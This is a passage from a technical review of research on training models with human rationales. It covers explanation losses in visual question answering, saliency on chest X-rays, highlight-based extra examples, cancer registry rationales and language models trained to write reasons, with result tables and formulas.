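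In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did this for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Their shifted test changes how often each answer to a type of question occurs from the training data. For example, if most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, many in the test pictures might be green. A model that answers without using the picture then does badly.

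They tested two published explanation losses, HINT and SCR. HINT penalises a model if its gradients rank the regions of a picture in a different order from a human attention map. SCR uses written explanations to identify the important regions, then penalises the model if unimportant regions influence the correct answer more than important ones do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the shifted test, averaged over five runs.

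| Evidence used in the loss | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-only training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions relevant to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn in every round of training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training a model to look at the wrong regions worked just as well as training it to look at the right ones. The differences between kinds of evidence were not statistically significant, and the HINT models trained on human evidence and on meaningless evidence were both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of the questions.

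Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the model partly unlearning which answers usually go with which questions. With HINT and human evidence, its accuracy on the training data fell from 84 to 74 percent. Unlearning these patterns helps when the test changes them, but on the ordinary version of the dataset, where they still hold, accuracy fell from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

To test this explanation, they replaced the evidence term with one that penalises the model for giving any answer, right or wrong. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, the model scored 48.9 percent on the shifted test. This matches the methods that rely on human annotators, even though the penalty requires no annotation.

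The human evidence did have some effect on which regions the models relied on. Training with it made the most influential region for a correct answer more likely to be among the three most relevant ones than training with the other kinds of evidence did. But this still happened for only 30 percent of correct answers with HINT and 20 percent with SCR.

The objection is weaker for the tests with planted shortcuts, because the penalty has to cover the grey squares to make the network ignore them, and random marks would mostly miss them. It is stronger for the attention results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares its loss only with label-only training, so some of the gains could come from regularisation. On Portuguese comments, Muscato and colleagues' attention method did as well with random words as with human highlights.

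### Better maps without better diagnoses

If explanation losses work by correcting where a model looks, models whose attributions fall more on the right evidence should also do better on test data that differs from the training data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this with chest X-rays.

One task was to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two sources. In the training data, 90 percent of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test data 90 percent came from the other. The rationale was a single circle that excluded the edges of every image, where the sources visibly differ. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the rationales were boxes around the affected areas. The shortcut in this task was whether the X-ray had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

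The researchers compared several ways of using these marks. GradMask, like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, penalises gradients outside the marked area, but it uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff trains the network to keep the same internal representation when the pixels outside the marked area are shuffled. The table also includes a network trained directly on the shuffled images. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the attribution matches the marked area.

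| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Training on shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from far below guessing to 0.68, although its attribution overlapped slightly less with the marked areas. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC only matched guessing. For enlarged hearts, the network with the highest AUC had one of the lowest overlaps. Better overlap reliably went with better test results only on an artificial task, where the shortcut was a small box in the corner.

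Ross and colleagues' penalty did worst on both tasks among the methods that use marks. This may be partly because its gradient contains the factor (1 − 2p), which lets a network reduce the penalty by making less confident predictions. GradMask doesn't have this factor. Viviano and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A model may generalise poorly because of a feature that isn't confined to one part of the image. For example, X-rays from two hospitals can differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the heart and lungs. A model can rely on such a difference inside the area that people marked as relevant, where the penalty doesn't apply. Its saliency maps would then look right even though it was still using the shortcut.

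These methods also worsened performance in some tests. When the training and test data had the same mix of sources, ActDiff reduced AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for detecting an enlarged heart. The result was similar for pneumonia with the mix of views, where AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so results may differ in milder cases.

### An objective that needs the right evidence

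Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded to Shrestha and colleagues by looking for an objective that would fail the random-evidence test in the right way, by losing its gains. They combined the label loss with four other terms:

λ₁·L_label + λ₂·L_suff + λ₃·L_unc + λ₄·L_align + λ₅·L_inv

L_align rewards similarity between the model's gradients and the human evidence, and L_inv penalises gradients on unimportant regions. L_suff is the label loss when the model receives only the important regions, and L_unc penalises confident answers when it receives only the unimportant ones.

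The table shows accuracy on shifted tests for three visual question answering datasets. The second column of results is for a baseline that hides random regions during training and uses no rationales.

| Dataset | Labels only | Random regions hidden | VisFIS | VisFIS with random evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

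With random evidence, VisFIS did worse than label-only training on all three datasets, so its gains are not just a regularisation effect. With human rationales, it also improved accuracy on ordinary test data, by 1.2 to 3 points over label-only training. HINT and SCR did not significantly beat the two baselines on any dataset. Shrestha and colleagues seem to have been right about the methods they examined, but their result doesn't extend to every use of rationales.

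The quality of the evidence probably affects the size of the gain. CLEVR-XAI's scenes are computer-generated, so a program can identify exactly which objects matter. GQA's evidence comes from detailed descriptions of each picture. Only VQA-HAT has evidence from people, who uncovered parts of a blurred picture with a mouse to find the answer. VisFIS beat the better baseline by 1.9 points on VQA-HAT's shifted test, compared with 4.7 on CLEVR-XAI's. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to evidence quality alone.

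Ying and colleagues also tried each term separately on CLEVR-XAI. Aligning the gradients raised accuracy on the shifted test by 4.8 points over label-only training, and showing the model only the important regions raised it by 4.1. Penalising gradients on unimportant regions, the idea closest to Ross and colleagues', added 2.1 points. Combining all the terms added 7.0 points. A pure explanation loss can help, although hiding random regions adds 2.3 points without any annotation.

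How the gains come about is less clear. On CLEVR-XAI, the full VisFIS model was more accurate than the label-only model, but its gradients agreed less with the human-style evidence (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). This fits the X-ray results. Ying and colleagues found a closer link between accuracy and agreement with the evidence when they examined about 4 million individual predictions and took faithfulness into account. When an explanation was faithful, the answer was right about 90 percent of the time if the explanation matched the evidence well and about 12.5 percent of the time if it matched poorly. When explanations were unfaithful, how well they matched the evidence had almost no relationship to accuracy.

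So a plausible explanation is a good sign only if it is also faithful, which is hard to establish for a single case. Even measuring both may not help much when choosing between models. Accuracy on ordinary test data predicted accuracy on the shifted test (correlation 0.86), and adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness did not improve the prediction.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer a different defence of these methods. Visual question answering models often receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and the detector makes mistakes. If it has missed a banana, an explanation loss can only direct the model to a region whose description doesn't mention one. Reich and Schultz found that these methods can be much more effective when they are tested with the relevant information guaranteed to be present.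 Earlier experiments may therefore have underestimated how much it helps to direct a model to the right evidence.

### Do the marks have to come from people?

To test the value of human evidence in CYBORG, Boyd and colleagues replaced the human saliency maps with masks from a program that finds the face in a picture. All four networks did better with these masks than with labels alone, but not as well as with the human maps. This suggests that the human maps do more than teach the networks to ignore the background.

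The 2024 follow-up makes the advantage look smaller. It adds a finer version of the automatic masks:

| Network | Labels only | Automatic face masks | Finer automatic masks | Human maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ResNet | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Inception | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The finer masks gave between three quarters and four fifths of the gain from human maps, without any annotators. The human maps in this table had settings tuned to each network and task. With the general settings that Boyd and colleagues recommend for new tasks, human maps scored only 0.62 to 0.63, so tuning mattered at least as much as the choice between human maps and finer masks.

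Neither paper includes a control with random maps, so part of the gain could be regularisation. A more informative control would give each face the human map of another face. The pictures are aligned, with the eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same places, so the swapped maps would still direct the network to those features. If they worked as well as the correct maps, a single average map would be enough for the whole task, and hundreds of people would not need to mark individual images.

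## Turning rationales into extra training examples

Researchers can also use highlights to create extra training examples, without computing any attribution. They copy an example, delete either the highlighted evidence or everything else, and train the model on both the edited copy and the original. The first experiments on annotator rationales worked this way.

### Less sure without the evidence

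Zaidan and colleagues built what they call contrast examples. Suppose an annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting" in a positive film review. A program copies the review without that phrase, and the classifier is trained to rate the copy as less likely to be positive than the original. The classifier can still label the copy positive, because the rest of the review may contain plenty of praise.

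Their classifier is linear. If w·x is the total of the word weights in the review, w·v the total for the copy, and y the label (+1 for positive, −1 for negative), the requirement is

y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

where μ sets how far the score has to drop. Training may violate the requirement at a cost, which helps when a highlight is poor.

The subtraction cancels every word that both versions contain, leaving only the condition that the weights of the deleted words add up to at least μ in the direction of the label. For a classifier this simple, a contrast example therefore has the same effect as adding the highlighted phrase to the training data as a small, separate example, which is how the researchers implemented it.

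One of them marked an average of eight or nine phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. The table shows percentage accuracy on 200 other reviews.

| Training reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights helped the classifier get about seven more of the 200 test reviews right. Half the highlights gave most of that gain. There was no clear difference between keeping all the highlights on some reviews and keeping some of the highlights on all of them, so marking only a few phrases per review may be enough.

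*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports a similar pattern for highlights that guide a model's attention. About 100 rationales, a small fraction of those available, improved results by about 2.5 points. Training on all the examples with only 50 or 100 rationales worked better than training on 200 examples with all their rationales.

Highlights could not replace the reviews, though. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed, and both did worse than one trained on the full reviews.

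They also timed two paid students and two of the authors. Labelling and highlighting together took one student 1.6 times as long as labelling alone. The ratios were 1.9 and 2.4 for the two authors, and 4.5 for the other student, who was the fastest at labelling.

These times allow a rough comparison between adding highlights and adding labels. If highlighting doubles the time per review, labelling 800 reviews and highlighting half of them takes as long as labelling 1,200. Training on those 800 reviews gave 89.2 percent accuracy, while training on 1,600 labelled reviews without highlights gave 88.5 percent. The difference is one or two test reviews, so highlighting gave about the same accuracy in three quarters of the time. At the second student's pace, labelling and highlighting the same reviews would take as long as labelling 2,200, and more labels might be the better choice.

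In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) repeated the test with four annotators and much smaller training sets. With 20 or 100 reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Highlights don't necessarily help more when labels are scarce, because 20 reviews also contain few highlighted phrases, which cover only a small part of the vocabulary.

The same paper has a newer method that doesn't edit the reviews. It estimates how an annotator's marks depend on the classifier's word weights, then fits those weights to both the labels and the marks. With 100 reviews, this raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points over a similar classifier trained on labels alone. It also matched or beat contrast examples for all four annotators, though the two methods started from different classifiers.

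### Keeping the evidence or removing it

In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so deleting a phrase from a copy of a review also changes the effect of the words that remain. Training on the evidence alone and training on the text without it therefore become separate methods. VisFIS (Ying et al.) uses both.

The first adds the usual label loss for a copy that contains only the evidence. The second trains the model to be unsure when it sees only the rest of the input. With K possible labels, it minimises

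(1/K) · Σ_k ln( (1/K) / p_k )

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to label k without the evidence. The result is zero if all the labels are equally likely. With ten labels, it is 1.85 if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

This is a much stronger requirement than the one in the film-review experiment, where the classifier only had to become less confident. It makes sense if the rationale covers all the evidence, but many highlights don't. When Metzner and colleagues deleted the highlighted text from cancer reports and trained on what was left, one model's accuracy was 88.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for full reports. A second model scored 90.0 percent either way. Penalising confidence on those shortened reports would train a model to ignore good evidence.

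When a rationale is removed from an example, something also has to take its place. Most words are missing from most reviews, so a review without "enchanting" still looks normal. Zaidan and Eisner point out that images have no such default, because a grey or white patch is also input to the model.

The choice of filler can matter a lot. Ying and colleagues tested two earlier methods that combine evidence-only training with the same kind of attribution penalty but treat the hidden regions differently. On the shifted test of VQA-HAT, the question-answering dataset with human evidence, the method that fills the hidden regions with random noise scored 29.3 percent, close to the 28.8 percent of label-only training, while the method that shuffles the regions' features scored 18.0 percent.

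A model can also learn to respond to the gap itself. The table shows each method's results with a fixed filler on CLEVR-XAI, the dataset of computer-generated scenes.

| Training | Accuracy from the evidence alone | Average confidence without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 49% | 55% |
| Evidence-only copies added | 77% | 81% |
| Low confidence without evidence | 11% | 4% |
| Both | 78% | 42% |

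Evidence-only copies made the model better at using the evidence, but also more confident when the evidence was missing. The low-confidence method made it unsure both when the evidence was missing and when only the evidence was shown. Each method on its own probably taught the model, at least in part, to treat all incomplete pictures the same way. When the two methods were combined, the model had to check which part was missing. On the shifted test with complete pictures, the low-confidence method alone added only 1.5 points, while evidence-only copies added 4.1.

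### Clothing on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues compared these two methods with attribution penalties in their clothing experiment. The model had to tell apart ten kinds of clothing, pasted at random sizes, angles and positions onto colour photographs. One version of the data had no shortcut, and each of the others had one of three:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- the subject of the background photograph
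- a colour cast over the whole image

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. In the shifted test it matched in 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. The training set had 20,000 images, and each test had 5,000.

The researchers trained a ResNet18, an older type of image network, from scratch. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type already trained on a large collection of photographs. For each network, they tested four additions to the label loss and a combination of all four. The table summarises the results for ResNet18.

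| Added to the label loss | Accuracy on the shifted test | Share of attribution on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss for the clothing on a plain background | Clearest gains, for squares and strongly matched backgrounds | Modest gains |
| Penalty for confidence when a disc covers the clothing | Rarely better | No consistent change |
| Penalty for attribution outside the clothing | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
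| Penalty for a mismatch between the attribution and the clothing's outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

Evidence-only training raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. Combining the methods sometimes helped against squares but often did worse than the best single method. The transformer showed the same pattern, but its gains were smaller because it relied less on the shortcuts to begin with.

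All the methods helped most when the shortcut was strong. Without a shortcut, none made a noteworthy difference, so the network learned little about clothing from the rationales that it couldn't learn from the labels.

To see what the networks relied on, the researchers tested them on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. After label-only training on images with squares, ResNet18 was more accurate with just the square than with just the clothing, even when the square had matched the class in only half the training images. Evidence-only training raised accuracy on the clothing relative to the shortcut more reliably than any other single method. This is good evidence that it changed how the network made decisions, as well as which parts of the image received attribution.

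The attribution penalties had a more superficial effect. They used gradients during training, and the improvement carried over well to other gradient-based explanations. It was weaker and less consistent with methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Some of the improvement was probably specific to gradients and had little to do with which parts of the image the network needed.

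Better-looking explanations were sometimes less faithful too. With the strongest squares, the combined method made ResNet18 more accurate on the shifted test, reduced its reliance on the square and moved its attribution towards the clothing. But faithfulness fell, probably because the attribution moved further than the network's reliance did. The original network's explanations pointed to the square, and they were accurate because the network did rely on it, even though that was a bad rule.

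These results differ from those for question answering, where an attribution penalty did slightly better than evidence-only copies. One possible reason is that cutting away the background of a clothing image removes the shortcut, the square, completely. In question answering, the model can still guess the usual answer from the wording of the question after parts of the picture are cut away.

### Colour casts and useful shortcuts

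Cutting out the evidence does not remove a colour cast. If most coats in the training data have a blue tint, the cut-out coats are blue too, so a network trained on the evidence alone can still learn to associate blue with coats. Attribution penalties have the same weakness, both here and with X-rays that differ in contrast across the whole image. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, no method reliably removed the colour shortcut.

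The rationale in this case identifies the right place but the wrong property. In a written rationale, a person could explain that the shape matters and the colour doesn't, which a mask can't show. Engineers could then randomise the colours in the training images.

Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy. Suppose a network uses only the square, which gives the right class for 95 percent of ordinary test images and 10 percent of shifted ones. Another network uses only the clothing and is right, say, 85 percent of the time on both. Switching from the first network to the second lowers accuracy by 10 points on ordinary images and raises it by 75 points on shifted ones. The actual networks used both the square and the clothing, but several of them also lost accuracy on ordinary images as they improved on shifted ones.

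Whether to accept such a loss depends on where people will use the model. A shortcut is useful if it is certain to persist, but developers can rarely be sure that it will, especially if the model will move to another hospital or the equipment may change.

The experiment's setup favoured rationales because a program extracted the exact outline of each piece of clothing, whereas people draw rough outlines and leave out relevant details. An evidence-only copy made from an incomplete rationale trains the model to give the right answer without the evidence it needs, which may encourage guessing.

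### Nearly 100,000 highlights in cancer reports

Metzner and colleagues tested evidence-only copies on a much larger scale, using the 99,125 highlights from cancer registries. Their 128,649 reports came from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, and the task was to identify which of 69 body sites a cancer started in.

The researchers added each rationale to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its report. After training, the model received new reports without highlights. As a control, they added the same number of extra labelled reports instead of the rationales. The base model was Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts. The second model added an attention mechanism to identify relevant words and phrases.

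The table includes macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the sites, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

| Training data | Base model: accuracy | Base model: macro-F1 | Second model: accuracy | Second model: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

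The rationales led to about 66 more correct answers from the base model on the 22,012 test reports, which is within the margin of error, while the additional reports led to about 400 more. The second model's accuracy rose half as much from the rationales as from the additional reports, and its macro-F1 rose about 70 percent as much.

The macro-F1 figures are less certain than their narrow published margins suggest, because some sites, such as the thymus, have only three test reports. A model that classifies one of those three correctly instead of none can raise its average F1 over all 69 sites by 0.007, so a few lucky answers on rare cancers could account for much of the second model's gain of 0.020.

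Filtering the rationales by sufficiency gave no clear improvement. Removing the worst 2.6 percent raised the base model's macro-F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but the second model's only from 0.617 to 0.620. A stricter filter that removed 16 percent gave 0.580 and 0.610. Accuracy changed by at most 0.002.

The researchers also added small numbers of rationales for ten common cancer sites. For the base model, the F1 scores of four of these sites were:

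| Cancer site | No rationales | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| Prostate | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.845 | 0.836 |
| Kidney | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Thyroid | 0 | 0.226 | 0.222 | 0.089 |

More rationales sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and neither the number of rationales nor the number of reports for a site explained the difference. The second model's scores were just as erratic, and its macro-F1 fell in all of these tests. Metzner and colleagues suggest that a small number of rationales may act as noise because these fragments look so different from full reports.

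Only the rationales were scarce in what they describe as a low-resource setting. All 87,252 reports stayed in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test training with few labels, where rationales should in theory help most.

The form of the rationales may also have limited the benefit. In preliminary tests, the researchers tried other ways of using them. Training the base model to predict which words people had highlighted left accuracy unchanged and lowered macro-F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Adding an attention layer guided by the highlights gave an accuracy of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for the base model with rationales as extra examples. That difference may come from the attention mechanism rather than the highlights, because the model with attention reached 0.898 without any rationales.

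### More labels or more reasons?

Metzner and colleagues conclude that people who want higher accuracy should spend their time labelling more reports. This is a reasonable reading of the table if producing a rationale takes as long as labelling a report, but the additional reports provided roughly 40 times as much text as the rationales, since the highlights averaged 14 words and the training reports nearly 600.

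Labeling new reports probably took more work than highlighting, too, because someone has to read each one. The specialists had already read the reports to check them, so highlighting added little work. The study doesn't report how long either task took.

If gains grow in proportion to the number of annotations, the results suggest that rationales are a better use of money than labels for the base model when a rationale costs less than a sixth as much as a label. For the second model, the limit is about half. The true limits are probably lower, since the first additional reports are likely to help more than later ones.

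Published measurements of the extra time rationales take fall on both sides of these limits. In the film-review study, highlighting added between 60 and 140 percent to the labelling time for three of the four annotators, so collecting more labels would be the better choice. In the study by McDonnell and colleagues, providing an excerpt added only about 7 percent for experienced crowd workers judging web pages. Rationales that add so little time could be worthwhile, although the base model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

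The control may also have had an advantage unrelated to its size. All the original training reports came from cases in which a specialist had corrected the software, while nearly 90 percent of the test reports were a random sample from the registries. New Jersey supplied 83 percent of the training reports but only 49 percent of the test reports. The additional reports seem to have come from the general collection, so they probably made the training data more like the test data. The rationales couldn't do this because they came from reports already in the training set.

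This mismatch might explain why the base model, after training on 1,500 thyroid reports, recognised none of the 529 thyroid cancers in the test. A fairer control would have used more reports from the same corrected cases, or rationales for a random sample of reports.

CYBORG compared training with human saliency maps to training on seven times as many images. This comparison had the opposite bias, because the extra images came from the same sources as the original ones. The value of more labels depends heavily on where the new examples come from, and neither experiment varied their source.

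*ER-Test* took annotation time into account and reached a different conclusion from the cancer study. It used an explanation loss instead of extra examples, on six datasets covering two text classification tasks. An hour spent on rationales improved accuracy on shifted tests more than an hour spent on labels, but the explanation loss had little effect on ordinary tests. The cancer study did not test on reports from a registry missing from the training data, where rationales might have been more useful.

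For cancer registries, the advice to use more reports is probably still right, because additional labels cost them almost nothing. The three registries already had about 1.57 million reports with a cancer site recorded as part of their normal work. The advice may not suit a hospital that has to pay a specialist to read every new report.

If someone has to read a new example anyway, collecting the label and the rationale together saves time. The four annotators of film reviews needed 4 to 38 percent less time to do both at once than separately. Metzner and colleagues agree that this yields the most benefit for the annotation work.

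## Training language models to produce written reasons

Another way to use written rationales is to train a language model to produce them. The model learns that "5" is a true answer to the question about Susan's calls, and also learns to write that she called all of her friends and has five. Researchers hope that learning to write reasons will also make the model's labels more accurate. Whether it does depends largely on how training combines the reasons and labels, and on whether the task takes several steps to solve. Most of the recent evidence comes from reasons that another model wrote.

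### Four ways to combine a label and a reason

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token of the desired output has its own loss, and training usually minimises the average over all tokens. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues compared four formats, shown here for the question about Susan:

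| Format | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Reason first | Susan called all of her friends, and she has five, so the answer is true. |
| Label first | True, because Susan called all of her friends, and she has five. |
| Mixed tasks | Only "true" in one example and the reason in another, with both kinds shuffled together |
| Paired tasks | The same two examples side by side, with a separate loss for each |

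A reason is usually much longer than a label, which causes a problem in the first three formats. Suppose the label takes one token and the reason takes 99. The average over all 100 tokens is then

0.01 · label loss + 0.99 · average loss per token of the reason

so the label has only 1 percent of the weight. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 50 percent, the label loss is 0.69. With a loss of 1 for each token of the reason, the average is 0.997. Raising the probability of the correct label to 99 percent would lower this only to 0.990. Training could achieve the same reduction by making the wording of the reason very slightly more predictable.

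The paired format averages each part on its own and then adds them:

label loss + average loss per token of the reason

The same improvement in the label now lowers the total from 1.69 to 1.01.

A model trained to write the reason before the label can also learn to copy the label from the reason, which normally reveals it, instead of working it out from the input. On a new text, the model has to write the reason itself, and a mistake in the reason carries over into the label.

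### Results for small and large models

Shi and colleagues assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, such as deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. They trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on one task at a time. The table shows average scores on five tasks, over three runs. The reason-first models wrote a reason before answering, and all the others gave the label directly.

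| Training format | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason first | 61.3 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label first | 68.1 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Mixed tasks | 70.5 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Paired tasks | 77.0 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the paired format beat label-only training, and its advantage shrank from 3.6 points for the smallest model to less than half a point for the two largest. Gains under half a point are hard to trust. In a separate test of different loss weights, the researchers again reported the 7-billion-parameter model's score for detecting a writer's stance with the same format. It was 94.1 instead of 94.5, which is below the 94.4 from label-only training.

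The balance between the two losses didn't matter much for the small models. Giving the label 25, 50 or 75 percent of the weight produced averages of 75.6, 77.2 and 76.7 for the smallest model, all above the 73.4 for labels alone. This fits the dilution argument, but dilution can't fully explain the scores, because the mixed format dilutes the label as much as the label-first format does and still scored higher.

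Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from the Chinese company Tencent, generated these reasons after the researchers gave it the correct label. It could also generate a justification for a wrong label. When the researchers gave it a label saying that "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" do not match, it wrote that the two questions have the same meaning but that the difference in expression might matter in some contexts. The researchers filtered out reasons that ended in the wrong answer and rewrote those that openly referred to a given label. The experiment is good evidence about how to train on written reasons, but it doesn't measure the value of human ones. Some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from Hunyuan-turbo to much smaller models.

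### Learning from reasons without writing them

When the paired models wrote a reason before answering, their average accuracy fell from 77.0 to 65.5 for the smallest model and from 91.8 to 88.1 for the largest. Training on the reasons and then asking the model for only the label worked best, and it is also faster.

To find out why, annotators examined cases that the 7-billion-parameter model got right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. Most of the mistakes were misreadings rather than faulty logic. In one case, a person commenting on a proposed ban on electric cycles wrote, "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk." The model took this as support for riding on the sidewalk and answered "against". Analysing every part of a text gives a small model more chances to misunderstand something, even when one phrase is enough to find the answer.

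This may not apply to much larger models. Before any of this training, writing a reason first made almost no difference to the two smallest models but raised the average by 1.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The researchers also trained models on all the other tasks and tested them on one that was missing from the training data. These are averages over four such tests, each with a single run:

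| Model size | No extra training | Labels only | Labels and reasons, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

The gains from reasons are larger on these unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, perhaps because a model trained on reasons learns ways of reading that carry over to other tasks, whereas labels are specific to one task. The paper emphasises that the 7-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter model without the extra training on two of the four tasks. Most of this improvement comes from the extra training in general rather than from the reasons. On reading comprehension, the larger model scored 80.0, while the smaller one scored 80.8 when trained on labels alone and 81.4 when trained on reasons as well.

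### Steps for arithmetic, labels for topics

All five of these tasks require working out what a text means, which may be why reasoning first did so badly. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the reason-first format on 18 more varied datasets, from school mathematics to the sentiment of reviews. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on about 20,000 examples per dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept only the reasons that ended in the correct answer.

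Compared with label-only training, training models to produce written reasons lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets. Writing out reasons lets a model record intermediate results when it solves a word problem, whereas a model that must answer immediately has to do the whole calculation without writing anything down. A model doesn't need to record intermediate results to decide whether a review is positive.

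Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 cases that the label-only model got right and the reason-trained model got wrong. In 57 of them the reason was illogical, and in 23 it merely restated the problem. In another 18 it made sense but missed the point. For example, one news item reported that Sun Microsystems was postponing a conference. The model described this as a company's decision and labeled the item business, but the correct category was science and technology.

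In a control experiment on three datasets, the researchers replaced each reason with an equally long string of meaningless markers, and accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training. Long outputs are therefore not harmful in themselves. The result doesn't rule out dilution of the label's share of the loss, because a model quickly learns to predict a fixed string perfectly, after which the string contributes almost nothing to the loss.

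Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasons help in proportion to a task's difficulty. One of their formulas predicts the gain from the accuracy of label-only training. The paper prints the formula's slope with a plus sign, which would predict a gain of at least 67 points on every task. With a minus sign, which fits the rest of the argument, the formula predicts a gain when label-only accuracy is below about 84 percent.

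That threshold does not hold for the Chinese tasks. On questions about Chinese linguistics, Shi and colleagues' smallest model scored 57.8 with labels alone and 45.5 with reasons first. The number of steps a task requires is probably a better guide to whether reasons help than its difficulty, because a task can be hard for a small model without requiring several steps.

### Knowing when the answer is uncertain

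Reasons can change a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A doctor or moderator who uses a model needs to know how far to trust a particular answer. When a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident, it is right about 70 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, with some randomness. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculated

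calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model is fully confident in 70 of 100 answers but only 80 percent of those are right. It has 60 percent confidence in the other 30, of which half are right. The error is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Training with reasons gave a lower error than label-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. The table shows the average for the five that improved most, which are the four mathematics datasets and a set of difficult science questions.

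| | Answer only | Reason, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After training | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Training on labels alone made the model badly overconfident on these questions, but training with reasons did not. This may be because a model can keep lowering its loss on a short label by raising the probability it assigns to that label, while a long reason gives it other things to learn.

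But some of the improvement in calibration comes from how calibration error is calculated. A model that gives the same answer all ten times has 100 percent confidence, so its calibration error equals its error rate. If such a model becomes more accurate, its calibration error falls by the same amount. Across the 18 datasets, the changes in accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated, at 0.97.

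However, the fitted line predicts a slight improvement in calibration when accuracy stays the same, and no change in calibration when accuracy falls by about six points. Reasons may therefore have some value for a system that passes its uncertain cases to a person, even on tasks where they don't produce more correct answers.

### Does it matter that a person wrote the reason?

The clearest case for human reasons comes from an experiment in which the alternative was a weak model. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared two crowdsourced datasets, CoS-E and ECQA, which explain answers to the same common-sense questions. CoS-E's reasons often just repeat the question with the answer inserted, as in "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants". ECQA's annotators had to explain why the right option fits and why the others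 don't.

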